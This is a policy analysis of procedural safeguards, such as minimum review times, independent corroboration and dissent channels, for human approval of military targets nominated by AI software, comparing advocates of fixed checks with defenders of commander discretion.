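# Procedural safeguards for human approval of targets nominated by algorithms

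## How a machine-nominated target reaches a human for approval

Targeting is the staff process by which armed forces choose what to attack and match a weapon, or some other means, to it. Finding possible targets used to take up much of the work, as analysts read intercepts, studied photographs and built up a file on each candidate. Software now does part of this by searching surveillance data for people or places that fit the pattern of a military target. Each one it proposes is called a nomination, and it can produce nominations faster than a staff can examine them. An authorised human still has to decide whether forces may strike the nominated target, a decision called approval. When nominations come quickly and all look plausible, approval can become a formality. Understanding the procedures proposed to prevent this requires knowing the usual steps by which a target moves through a military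 staff.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks options for a human who makes the final decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select a target and apply force with no further human input. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two. It finds that autonomous weapons are used only once a mission is under way, while decision-support software can influence several phases, including drawing up target lists. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle may fire on the bus, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a human acts on the mistaken output.

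Much therefore depends on that human and on how far they are affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become "a passive approver of system recommendations". They add that the way a force uses the two kinds of system can blur the line between them in practice.

This section follows an invented case. A system combines satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and vehicle tracks, and marks a three-storey building in a provincial town as a probable brigade command post, with a score of 91 out of 100. A clinic stands 130 metres away. The steps below follow American procedure, as set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's general doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), and their detailed staff instruction, *Target Development Standards* (2016). When the standards became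 public, Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted their warning, printed in bold, that carelessness in target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

### Target development and vetting

A target analyst is the first person to see the nomination. The screen shows the score, the location and whatever images and intercepts the designers chose to display, but not several of the decisions that produced the score. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides these decisions into stages. People first decide that a class of things, such as enemy command posts, is lawful to attack. They then choose a method for sorting candidates into that class, in this case software, and the features to sort by, perhaps antennas, military radio traffic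 and staff cars. The system then classifies the particular building. Errors can enter at each stage, and Wolf argues that the legal duty to take precautions covers all of them. If a taxi dispatcher's office also has antennas, constant radio traffic and cars outside, the analyst will see a high score and an accurate photograph of the antennas, even though the building is not a command post.

Planners can also mistake one building for another, as they did when NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. Nobody had judged an embassy to be a lawful target. Wolf observes that current procedures usually require either classification or identification, because they are designed for soldiers who decide when they physically encounter a person or object. A target nominated from data often needs both, especially when it is a person whom the force must then find.

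In target development, the analyst builds an electronic folder with the building's location, function and description, the sources, the expected effect of a strike on the enemy, and nearby places that a strike might damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require an independent quality check on the folder. A folder that fails goes back to whoever nominated the target, with detailed feedback. If a program nominated the target, someone has to pass that feedback to the people who maintain the program, or the same mistake will recur.

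The next step, vetting, is an intelligence function. Four agencies examine the folder: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepts). Their analysts can check it against their own intelligence under nine headings, from location to sourcing. Each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain, and a nonconcurring agency must give its reasons. The votes settle only whether the building is what the folder claims it is. Any objection to striking it has to wait for validation. In a sample folder within the standards, the imagery agency concurs but asks staff to relabel an "unidentified area" on the graphic as a "recreation area" and add it to the collateral damage considerations.

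The agencies normally have ten working days to respond. A command that can justify the urgency may ask for an answer within 48 hours or sooner. A vetting session should hold about 20 candidates, and a larger batch also needs a justification. A system that produced 100 nominations a day would therefore fill five sessions daily. Both deadlines limit how long the agencies may take, but neither sets a minimum time for reviewing a folder.

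The American military has not settled how much vetting it wants. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed commanders to skip vetting but advised against it, because skipping it raised their operational risk. Two years later they described vetting as an optional step for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use. They reasoned that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the hard cases. This is a sensible way to use scarce analysts, but it depends on somebody correctly sorting the risky targets from the routine ones. If a commander sorts targets by the software's score, the errors most likely to go unvetted are those the software scored with confidence. Even when a target is vetted and the vote is adverse, the commander may still strike it.

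### Validation and the no-strike list

The validation authority is usually a general or admiral, often the joint force's operations director or a representative. This officer sees the folder, the agencies' votes and a legal adviser's recommendation. If an agency has not replied, staff must report the missing reply and may not record it as an abstention. The officer then decides whether striking the building would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when the military may use force. In American usage the building becomes a "target" only at this point. It goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the validator attaches conditions. In the invented case the lawyer recommends no strike during the clinic's opening hours, and the entry must record who imposed the restriction, why, and who may lift it.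 Staff validate the target once for planning and again for engagement.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the verification rule is probably customary law, which binds states without a treaty. He explains that "feasible" means practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations, so the duty does not require every conceivable check.

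Staff also compare the location with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. The clinic is on the list, but the building is not. Had the building been a registered school, staff would have needed evidence of military use and a change in its status. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) includes a procedure for making that change. A listing does not always mean that an attack would be unlawful, because a place may be listed for policy reasons alone. Germany entered a reservation on this point to *AJP-3.9* (2016), a since-replaced edition of NATO's targeting doctrine. The list contains only what someone has entered, so it would not include a family that moved into the ground floor last week.

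### Estimate, approval and release

A collateral damage analyst then estimates how many civilians a strike is likely to kill or injure, using the proposed weapon and fuze, the aimpoint, dated imagery and the distance to protected places. One sample folder in the 2016 standards has a casualty estimate of 13 by day and 20 by night, with a note that the ground commander must confirm that no civilians are in the target area before the attack. The figures come from a repeatable method, not from a count of the people inside. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus (2026), analysts qualify in a five-day course with twelve hours of practical exercises.

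American commanders used to compare the estimate with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. American doctrine dropped the value in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number commanders lose the "forcing mechanism" for discussing how many casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated. Under the doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still refer a target to the Secretary of Defense or the President when collateral damage concerns exceed the criteria set for a theatre of war. They also rule out deciding any strike on casualty figures alone.

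The officer with authority to strike may see less information about the building than the people who reviewed it earlier. For planned strikes, the joint force commander receives a draft list of targets in order of priority and a briefing on the reasoning behind the plan, then makes one decision to approve, reject or amend the list as a whole. The command post could be a single line on that list, with a name, a priority, a weapon and an estimate. The officer can ask to see its folder. Analysts, agencies and a lawyer have already endorsed the recommendation, and the officer cannot easily tell how much each of them relied on the score of 91. By this stage, the analyst's automation bias can look like agreement among several people.

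Days may pass between approval and attack. Commands set a cut-off date for the intelligence behind each target, and once that date passes, staff should take the target off the list until it has been vetted and validated again. At release, the aircrew or weapon operator sees the coordinates, the restrictions and a live sensor picture. Under the 2018 doctrine, identification continues until the engagement is over, in case some change affects the decision to strike. A last look is a check for civilians just before release, or while the crew can still divert the weapon. The crew may well notice children in the yard, but they cannot tell that the radio traffic came from taxis.

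### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

All of this describes deliberate targeting, in which a force plans strikes in advance on targets it knows about. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become vulnerable, during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Suppose the software marks the building at two in the afternoon, and intercepts suggest that the brigade staff will leave by evening. The people in the operations centre work through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Positive identification happens during "fix", while validation, the legal check, the collateral damage estimate and the approval all happen during "target". Neither the ten-day vetting round nor the 48-hour version would finish by evening.

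The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold dynamic targets to the same general standards of diligence as deliberate ones, but concede that staff may know them in less detail. A target is developed enough when the intelligence supports the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, which leaves much to the judgement of staff working under time pressure. An aircraft with its own sensors and weapons may carry out the whole sequence with a much shorter approval process. For the most urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs advise making as many decisions as possible beforehand, through criteria that the commander sets and staff rehearse. Machine nomination fits this advice because software can apply preset criteria to every building in a province, but any flaw in the criteria would then affect every assessment.

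Planned strikes also pass through the six steps, mainly to confirm earlier decisions. Allies differ on how much they must confirm. Italy's reservation to the NATO doctrine states that only dynamic targets must always be positively identified in the execution phase. On that reading, the identification behind a planned strike on the command post could date from when its target folder was created.

### Six proposed safeguards

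Advocates of stronger approval procedures propose six changes to this route. How well any of them works is in dispute, and armed forces have adopted them unevenly.

| Safeguard | What it asks | Where it acts | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | A reviewer spends at least a fixed time on each nomination before passing or approving it | Target development, validation, approval | Haste |
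| Cap on cases per reviewer | No reviewer handles more than a set number of nominations in a given period | Vetting, validation, approval | Overload |
| Independent corroboration | Staff confirm the nomination with evidence that does not derive from the same source | Target development, vetting | Shared error, where several checks rest on one faulty source |
| Last look | Someone checks for civilians just before release, or while the crew can still divert the weapon | Release | Stale information |
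| Dissent channel | Anyone in the process can object, and a responsible officer must answer or record the objection | Every step up to release | Silence from people who have doubts |
| Red team | A group with no stake in the list attacks the reasoning behind a target or the whole list | Before approval of a list, and at intervals afterwards | Unexamined error across a list |

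## The case for fixed minimum checks before every approval

Advocates of fixed minimum checks want the six safeguards to be conditions of approval that a commander may not waive, even when short of time. On this view, a signature counts as human approval only if the person signing had time to examine the nomination, knew what it was based on, could compare it with other evidence and had the standing to refuse. No single author sets out the whole argument. Lawyers, humanitarian organisations and policy researchers have supplied parts of it, but most of them do not draw its conclusion.

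### From legal duty to fixed rule

The argument starts from the rule of proportionality, which bans attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. No formula settles what counts as excessive. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025), an international lawyer at Utrecht University, explains that lawyers ask what a "reasonable military commander" would decide, meaning a trained and competent commander acting in good faith, in similar conditions and on the information available at the time. Dorsey argues that a person has to do this reasoning because it depends on context that a statistical estimate leaves out.

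The International Committee of the Red Cross extends the point to attacks in general in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that the humans who plan, decide on or execute an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. If nobody made the determination, the approval does not meet the legal requirement, even if an authorised officer signed it.

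A person can make the determination only under certain conditions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, lists training, information, time and procedures. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, adds authority and institutional support. In the invented case of the supposed command post, an analyst who suspects that the antennas belong to a taxi firm needs a few minutes to follow this up, some idea of what produced the score of 91, a source that does not repeat the same radio traffic, and the freedom to refuse without being reprimanded. If any one of these is missing, the others help little; an hour of study, for example, is no use if the screen shows only the material that misled the software.

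Human Rights Watch argues that decision-makers who cannot see how unreliable an output is are applying the law to information they cannot test. It attributes this to several causes, including software whose reasoning no human can read, undisclosed data, official or commercial secrecy, missing documentation and lack of time. A longer review helps with the lack of time and perhaps with the missing documentation, but not with secrecy or unreadable software. A minimum review time could therefore protect only part of what judgement needs.

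Pressure to act quickly removes these conditions. Dorsey gives the example of software producing target lists so long that staff, short of time, skip verifying or validating targets entirely. Human Rights Watch reports that when the British army tested a prototype targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, the system's backers said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many governments and civil society groups at the June 2026 talks worried that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed human judgement.

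The incentives also favour speed. Everyone in the operations centre sees the loss if a commander waits for a second source and the target drives away. But if the commander doesn't wait and the building turns out to be a taxi office, the people harmed are outside the room, and the staff may never learn of it. The ICRC adds that automation bias is especially pronounced under stress. So when a check is most inconvenient, staff are also least able to judge whether they can skip it. This is the main reason to make that decision for them beforehand.

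Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare for lawfulness. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania), doubt that reviewing software before use is enough. They think that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has used in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of such a review, and that the difficulty comes from the volume of targets the systems produce and the way staff use them. They also cite the American system Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video until its operators adapted it for targeting. A review completed at the time of purchase would not have covered the new use, whereas a check attached to each approval applies however the software has changed.

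Human Rights Watch gives the legal reason why hurry does not excuse a missing check. The duty to take precautions extends only to what is feasible, but a party that chooses a method of warfare that shortens the time for verification cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems right, but it covers only the time pressure that a force creates for itself. In the invented case, the brigade staff may really be leaving the building by evening. The enemy has set that deadline, and this reasoning does not allow a commander to ignore it.

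The case for requiring the minimum checks even in urgent cases also depends on how exceptions would be used in practice. Software that searches continuously for moving targets can make almost every nomination look urgent, so an exception for urgent cases could grow until it covered most nominations.

A minimum review time fixed in advance is also easier to enforce. A captain is more likely to tell a general that the required twenty minutes have not passed than that the review was inadequate, which would criticise a superior's judgement. An inspector can check the elapsed time in a log, whereas anyone can claim to have taken "sufficient" time. The minimum could vary by target, with ten minutes for a tank in open desert and two hours for a building near a clinic, as long as a person rather than the software sorts targets into these categories.

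### What the advocates ask for

The published demands are weaker than this argument would justify. The ICRC comes closest to a fixed check, in an annex of sixteen preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems. It says users "must" assess information from all sources reasonably available and must not rely on the software's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment. This duty is definite enough that a staff could clearly breach it, but it has two gaps. Less intelligence is "reasonably available" when time is short, so hurry can shrink the duty. The wording also does not require the other sources to be independent of the data that the software used.

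The ICRC's wording on time is much weaker. It says armed forces "should consider" how to maintain what it calls tactical patience, which may involve purposely slowing down at certain points to allow deliberation. A force that considered this and decided against it would have complied.

Assaad and Dorsey want safeguards that preserve the human's authority to override or question a nomination, particularly when time is short, but they do not say what would protect someone who used that authority. Marijan asks states to give commanders and operators "sufficient training, time, authority and institutional support", without saying how much is sufficient. She is more specific about records, saying that operators, commanders and legal advisers should document their decisions in a form that allows independent review from outside the force.

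In her policy note, Dorsey analyses in detail how judgement erodes and makes six general recommendations. One is for safeguards that keep proportionality assessments rooted in human judgement, but she names no particular safeguard. The others concern understanding the risks, training, reducing civilian harm, attention to the effects on human reasoning, and wider international discussion. She wrote the note for a commission set up by the Dutch government, and it does not represent the commission's view.

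A submission to the United Nations by Dorsey and three other scholars is equally general. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* lists its three steps: reassert human legal and cognitive reasoning, recognise how the software influences judgement, and strengthen global discussion. These steps are too broad for a staff officer to tell whether a given approval complied with them.

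| Demand | Who makes it | How definite it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and never use it as the sole basis for a legal assessment | ICRC | Named duty |
| Carry out a legal review of software that forms part of the process of using a weapon, and update it when the use changes | ICRC | Named duty, but before use and not at each approval |
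| Document decisions so that outsiders can review them | Marijan | Named duty |
| Preserve the human's authority to override or question a nomination | Assaad and Dorsey | Named duty, with no procedure attached |
| Give users sufficient training, time, authority and support | Marijan | No measure of "sufficient" |
| Keep speed and scale within users' cognitive capacities | Human Rights Watch | No measure of capacity |
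| Slow down at certain points | ICRC | Something to consider |
| Adopt safeguards that keep proportionality a human judgement | Dorsey | General aim |

None of these demands contains a number, and nobody appears to have published a numerical cap on nominations per reviewer elsewhere, although one proposal does set a minimum review time of five seconds. The Human Rights Watch demand about cognitive capacities implies a cap but doesn't specify its size. The ICRC would limit the number of engagements that an autonomous weapon can undertake, but it also gives no figure, and its limit concerns a different kind of system. The American guideline does give a number, about 20 candidates per vetting session, but it applies to a batch, and a command can exceed it by giving a justification.

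A minimum review time would by itself cap the number of nominations a reviewer can handle. With a twenty-minute minimum, a reviewer could review at most 24 in an eight-hour shift. A system that produced 100 nominations a day would need five reviewers at that step, or some nominations would have to wait. A cap alone would not ensure a minimum review time, because a reviewer limited to 24 cases a day could approve all of them in the first fifteen minutes.

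The missing figures may reflect a lack of evidence for any particular one, but Dorsey's argument suggests another reason. She objects to the old non-combatant casualty cut-off value, arguing that it turned civilian harm into a numerical tolerance. She also warns of anchoring, in which an early figure pulls later judgements towards it. Holewinski, by contrast, regretted the loss of the cut-off value.

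A minimum review time sets how long a reviewer must look but leaves the decision open. It could still become an anchor. If the minimum is twenty minutes, many reviewers will probably stop at twenty, even when a folder needs an hour.

### The premises that opponents deny

Some critics of machine nomination think conditions on approval are not enough. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, call on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. Human Rights Watch also wants an immediate moratorium, and lists human control within users' cognitive capacities among the steps to complete before the moratorium ends. It therefore provides much of the argument for minimum checks, but does not propose that armies keep nominating targets by machine in the meantime.

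Opponents who would leave the checks to commanders can agree that the law requires human judgement and still reject a fixed minimum. They can argue that no one person has to make the whole judgement, since the officer who approves the strike may reasonably rely on the staff who examined the case earlier. Advocates reply that these people may all be relying on the same score from the algorithm.

A second disagreement is about whether the law already requires fixed checks. The treaty's duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible at the time, so a check required in all circumstances goes further than the treaty. Advocates can defend such a check as good policy, but not as an existing legal requirement.

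Opponents also dispute that slower approvals are safer. Delay may let a target move into a crowded street, or leave soldiers under fire for longer. The ICRC accepts that careful use of these systems may allow quicker and more comprehensive analysis, which can improve compliance with the law and reduce risks to civilians. If the software has already found the clinic and its opening hours, twenty minutes of compulsory checks may add nothing.

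The claim that pressure removes checks can also be challenged. Much of the evidence that advocates of fixed minimums offer for it comes from reporting on Israeli operations in Gaza, and opponents can answer that a disciplined force with good doctrine would behave differently. They can also ask why a commander who skips validation under pressure would respect a minimum review time. The advocates' best answer is that the log would record the breach, which helps only if someone outside that commander's chain of command reads it.

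## The case for leaving the checks to commanders and existing doctrine

The Pentagon, the Israeli military and many scholars of the law of war think approval already has the safeguards it needs. A trained officer approves each strike, under the law of war and under orders that can be stricter than the law. How long that officer should study a nomination depends on the target, the threat and what the staff already know. Twenty minutes may be too long for a rocket launcher that is about to fire, and too short for a man whom software has linked to an armed group through his phone calls. No review time set in advance suits both cases, so the choice should stay with the officer who knows the circumstances and will answer for the result.

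The American government has long tied accountability to the chain of command. The U.S. government's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement for talks in Geneva, lists a clear operational chain of command among the practices that help to ensure accountability. Those talks concerned autonomous weapons, but the point also applies to decision-support software, where an officer approves each strike. A fixed minimum for checking might weaken accountability. If a strike goes wrong, an officer who waited the required twenty minutes can cite the rule as a defence, whereas one who had to judge how much checking was enough must justify that judgement.

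In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Houston Cantwell, a retired American brigadier general, describes a case where discretion worked well. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from four directions in a town. By his account, the law and the rules of engagement allowed the pilots to drop 500-pound bombs on the buildings, but they held back because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby structures and nobody in the convoy was being killed. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions. But Cantwell could see the town for himself, and an officer with only a score of 91 and a line on a target list has much less to judge by.

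### Feasible precautions and the time available

The legal argument is that the law requires a feasible effort to take precautions, not a set amount of time. Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery captain in the Texas Army National Guard and a law student, makes this argument in *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. She finds that the law of war sets no minimum standard for precautions beyond feasibility. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats the time available as one factor in how a commander can meet the rule of proportionality.

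Her example is counterfire, shooting back at enemy artillery before it moves. If shells are landing, the law lets a commander act on incomplete information assessed in good faith. If the same unit is searching for enemy guns without that pressure, it has time to analyse patterns, validate the target and consider nearby civilians, and the law requires more of it. A single minimum would be too strict in the first situation or too lax in the second. The example suits her argument because enemy guns are plainly military and the enemy's fire creates the time pressure, but with the supposed command post, the staff's main difficulty is finding out what the building is.

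Israeli analysts reportedly sometimes took 20 seconds to approve the output of Lavender, a system that sorts information on suspected fighters. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point and the University of Reading, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that this figure means little in isolation, since reviewing the output is only one step in a longer process. Israeli experts quoted in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) likewise say the software is used in the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target, and the Israeli military says that a more senior intelligence officer reviews the analyst's conclusion.

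This answer works only if the people at the later steps look at the evidence afresh, and Schmitt does not claim to know whether they did. He had no first-hand knowledge of how Israeli forces used the systems, and relied on press reports, published explanations, his own experience and conversations with targeting experts.

Existing doctrine can impose its own checks. Schmitt notes that American practice sometimes requires several independent sources before staff identify something as a potential military objective. He also expects Israel's unpublished procedure to require particular kinds of verification for sensitive targets. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) explains that rules of engagement can add conditions for one city or one phase of a war, whether to serve strategy, control escalation or comply with the law. A commander can tighten such rules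 near a crowded town and relax them at the front, which is harder to do with a number written into a statute.

### What delay costs

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the American war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the four-star general in charge of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, at first had to approve every bomb dropped in Afghanistan. He says these restrictions once made American forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. He adds that planners working against Islamic State in Syria in 2015 told him approval for a target could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

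Deptula's story qualifies the advocates' point that the victims of a hasty strike are out of sight, because the people an escaped leader goes on to kill are also out of sight, and nobody can count them. But the story is weak evidence against a minimum review time. The delays he describes came from sending every decision to one general and from demanding certainty, and a twenty-minute minimum would have added very little to 45 days.

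Deptula's point about a war with China is stronger. He expects such a war to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. At twenty minutes each, reviewing 10,000 targets would take more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts for a single step of the process. He also expects many of those targets to be far from civilians, such as a missile commander in a deep bunker. That weakens the case against minimum review times that vary by target, because staff could set a very short one for the bunker. An anonymous Defense Department official warned in the same article that using speed to gain an advantage greatly increases the risk to civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

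American diplomats add that fixed standards would hold back U.S. forces against enemies who accept no such limits. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, asserts that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing humans with AI. Even if that is true, it shows only that slowness is a serious disadvantage. Destroying a taxi office still uses up a weapon and gains nothing against any enemy.

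### Software as a protection for civilians

Defenders of discretion also argue that the software itself protects civilians. An intelligence staff receives more material than it can read, and Schmitt points out that overlooked or misrouted intelligence can be a significant cause of targeting errors. Software can bring the relevant reports together, update them faster than analysts could, and leave more time to assess the target. It may also show which part of a building the enemy uses, so planners can choose a weapon that spares the rest. Schmitt thinks it at least arguable that failing to use such systems would, in some circumstances, breach the duty to take precautions.

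Ezekannagha agrees that using AI can be a feasible precaution, but argues that better information raises what the law expects of a commander, who must understand the tools and question their assumptions. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective, including open-ended rules such as proportionality.

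The benefit depends on what a command does with the time it saves. If software sorts the intercepts in seconds, the analyst could spend twenty minutes finding out whether a taxi firm uses the building, or the command could use that time for more nominations. Schmitt's argument depends on the first use, which the software does not guarantee.

Schmitt also doubts that people defer to machines as readily as critics fear. He thinks analysts and commanders often trust their own instincts more, and that this can endanger civilians too, when an experienced officer dismisses a correct warning. He bases this view on military experience and gives no measurements.

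Because of that worry, some people want software to check the human's evidence. At an exhibition in Washington in 2025, the data company Palantir demonstrated a tool, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, that requires the operator to search the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian places. The search always covers the no-strike list, and commanders can add other data, such as phone locations. A second Palantir tool scans aid workers' reports, videos and social media posts for signs of civilians, and the operator confirms or rejects each finding. In the invented case, such a search might find the family that moved into the ground floor last week.

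The commander still decides how far and how often to search. A 100-metre radius would miss the clinic, which is 130 metres away. The tool looks for civilians near the target, so it may not reveal that the target itself is a taxi office. Palantir's sales demonstration does not establish how many civilians the tools would save in combat. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could improve armies' records. She also saw a tension between AI's speed and the need to study carefully who lives near a target.

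### Official statements in 2026

Scholars who defend discretion usually stress how careful the existing process is, but American officials have put more weight on speed. In an AI strategy issued in January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the new title for the defence secretary), writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He orders work on AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and wants contracts to allow the military "any lawful use" of AI.

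Hegseth also creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The obstacles he lists include slow testing, contracting and data sharing. Defense One (2026) counts ethical considerations among them. The public text does not discuss how officers approve strikes or how to limit civilian harm. Target vetting rests on military instructions rather than a statute, but Hegseth does not name it as an obstacle.

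On 2 March, two days into the American campaign against Iran, Pete Hegseth told reporters that forces were fighting with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement", according to the Department of War's official transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. General Dan Caine, beside him, said that the force had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, after months and in some cases years of planning. This is a serious reply to critics who infer haste from the number of strikes, because staff may have studied each target long before. However, it does not apply to targets that software nominates once a campaign is under way.

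Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets. He also said that AI could cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds, so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. In April he repeated that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. His assurance that humans decide leaves open how long they look at a nomination and what they compare it with, and his account of the benefits suggests that much of the saved time is used to speed up operations.

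### Flexible rules and no new rules

Some defenders of discretion oppose any new binding rule. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that American delegates at talks in Geneva in March 2026 rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts the United States, Israel and Russia among only about a dozen states that oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). The November review conference agreed only to continue work for two more years (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). These negotiations don't settle how an officer should approve a target nominated by software, but the American objection to a single threshold applies to that approval as well as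 to autonomous weapons.

Others accept rules that leave room for circumstances. Ezekannagha wants each unit to adopt standing procedures suited to its mission. Staff would regularly check the data that feeds the system, a named person at each level would be accountable for it, and only an officer of a set rank could approve changes to the no-strike list or the casualty settings. Operators would also have to be able to edit the fire commands the software proposes. Mako and Al-Thani go further. They accept that the American approach is flexible, but think it needs minimum review protocols and tighter control of high-risk functions if it is to last.

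*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that accepts military AI, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. It calls human judgement below that threshold "presumptively unreliable" in many settings, which leaves room for exceptions. The group's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) defends a legal minimum of human involvement as necessary for military effectiveness, which answers the claim that such rules only help the enemy. But a five-second minimum would hardly slow anyone down, since a reviewer could approve 5,760 nominations in an eight-hour shift and still comply.

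### The premises in dispute

Critics doubt that officers keep real discretion when nominations come this fast. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or over 340 a day, and argues that scores and thresholds steer commanders towards the machine's choices. If so, refusing fixed rules protects discretion that commanders have already lost. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, raises the same doubt, describing a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for recommendations that he or she neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit.

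Critics also dispute that the institutions behind existing doctrine are still intact. In March 2026, after a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, NPR reported that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams by 90 percent. These teams map civilian life around targets and advise commanders on reducing harm. An unnamed official said Central Command had one staff member assigned to this work. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) makes a similar complaint about posts meant to ensure compliance with the laws of war. Staff shortages can leave commanders with full authority to ask for more checks but nobody to carry them out.

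*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* raises a different objection to the claim about better data. It traces the habit of turning targeting into numbers from the Vietnam War to current software, and argues that attackers must do everything their duties of care and precaution require before and during any weighing of civilian harm. On that view, a more precise casualty estimate helps only after staff have looked for ways to avoid the casualties.

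Someone also has to review afterwards how commanders used their discretion. The law judges them only on what they knew at the time, so without a record of what the screen showed and how long the officer looked at it, an investigator cannot tell a reasonable quick decision from a careless one. Ezekannagha wants authority for urgent strikes to be clear and traceable but does not ask units to record what the officer saw or for how long.

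## The case that approval checks cannot fix machine-paced targeting

Suppose the staff in the invented case did everything the advocates of minimum checks ask. The analyst spent twenty minutes on the folder, all four agencies concurred, and the approving officer was free to refuse, but the force still destroyed a taxi office. Some critics would expect this outcome when software sets the pace of targeting. They think a better approval step is the wrong remedy because most of the decision is made before an officer approves anything. They also think it may do harm by making governments and the public comfortable with a process they might otherwise reject.

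### What is settled before approval

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, an essay on the international law site Opinio Juris, Villar distinguishes control over an attack from judgement about it. An officer has control if he or she can stop the strike in time. Judgement also requires knowing enough about the circumstances to work out whether the law allows the strike. A civilian, for instance, loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, so whether a strike is lawful can depend on what one person is doing at the time.

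Villar, a doctoral researcher at the University of Aberdeen, argues that software which generates targets removes this knowledge. A machine-learning system selects features that occurred together in its training data, whether or not they matter legally, and produces a finished proposal. In the invented case, someone who listened to the radio traffic might have heard addresses and fares, but the officer sees only the score of 91.

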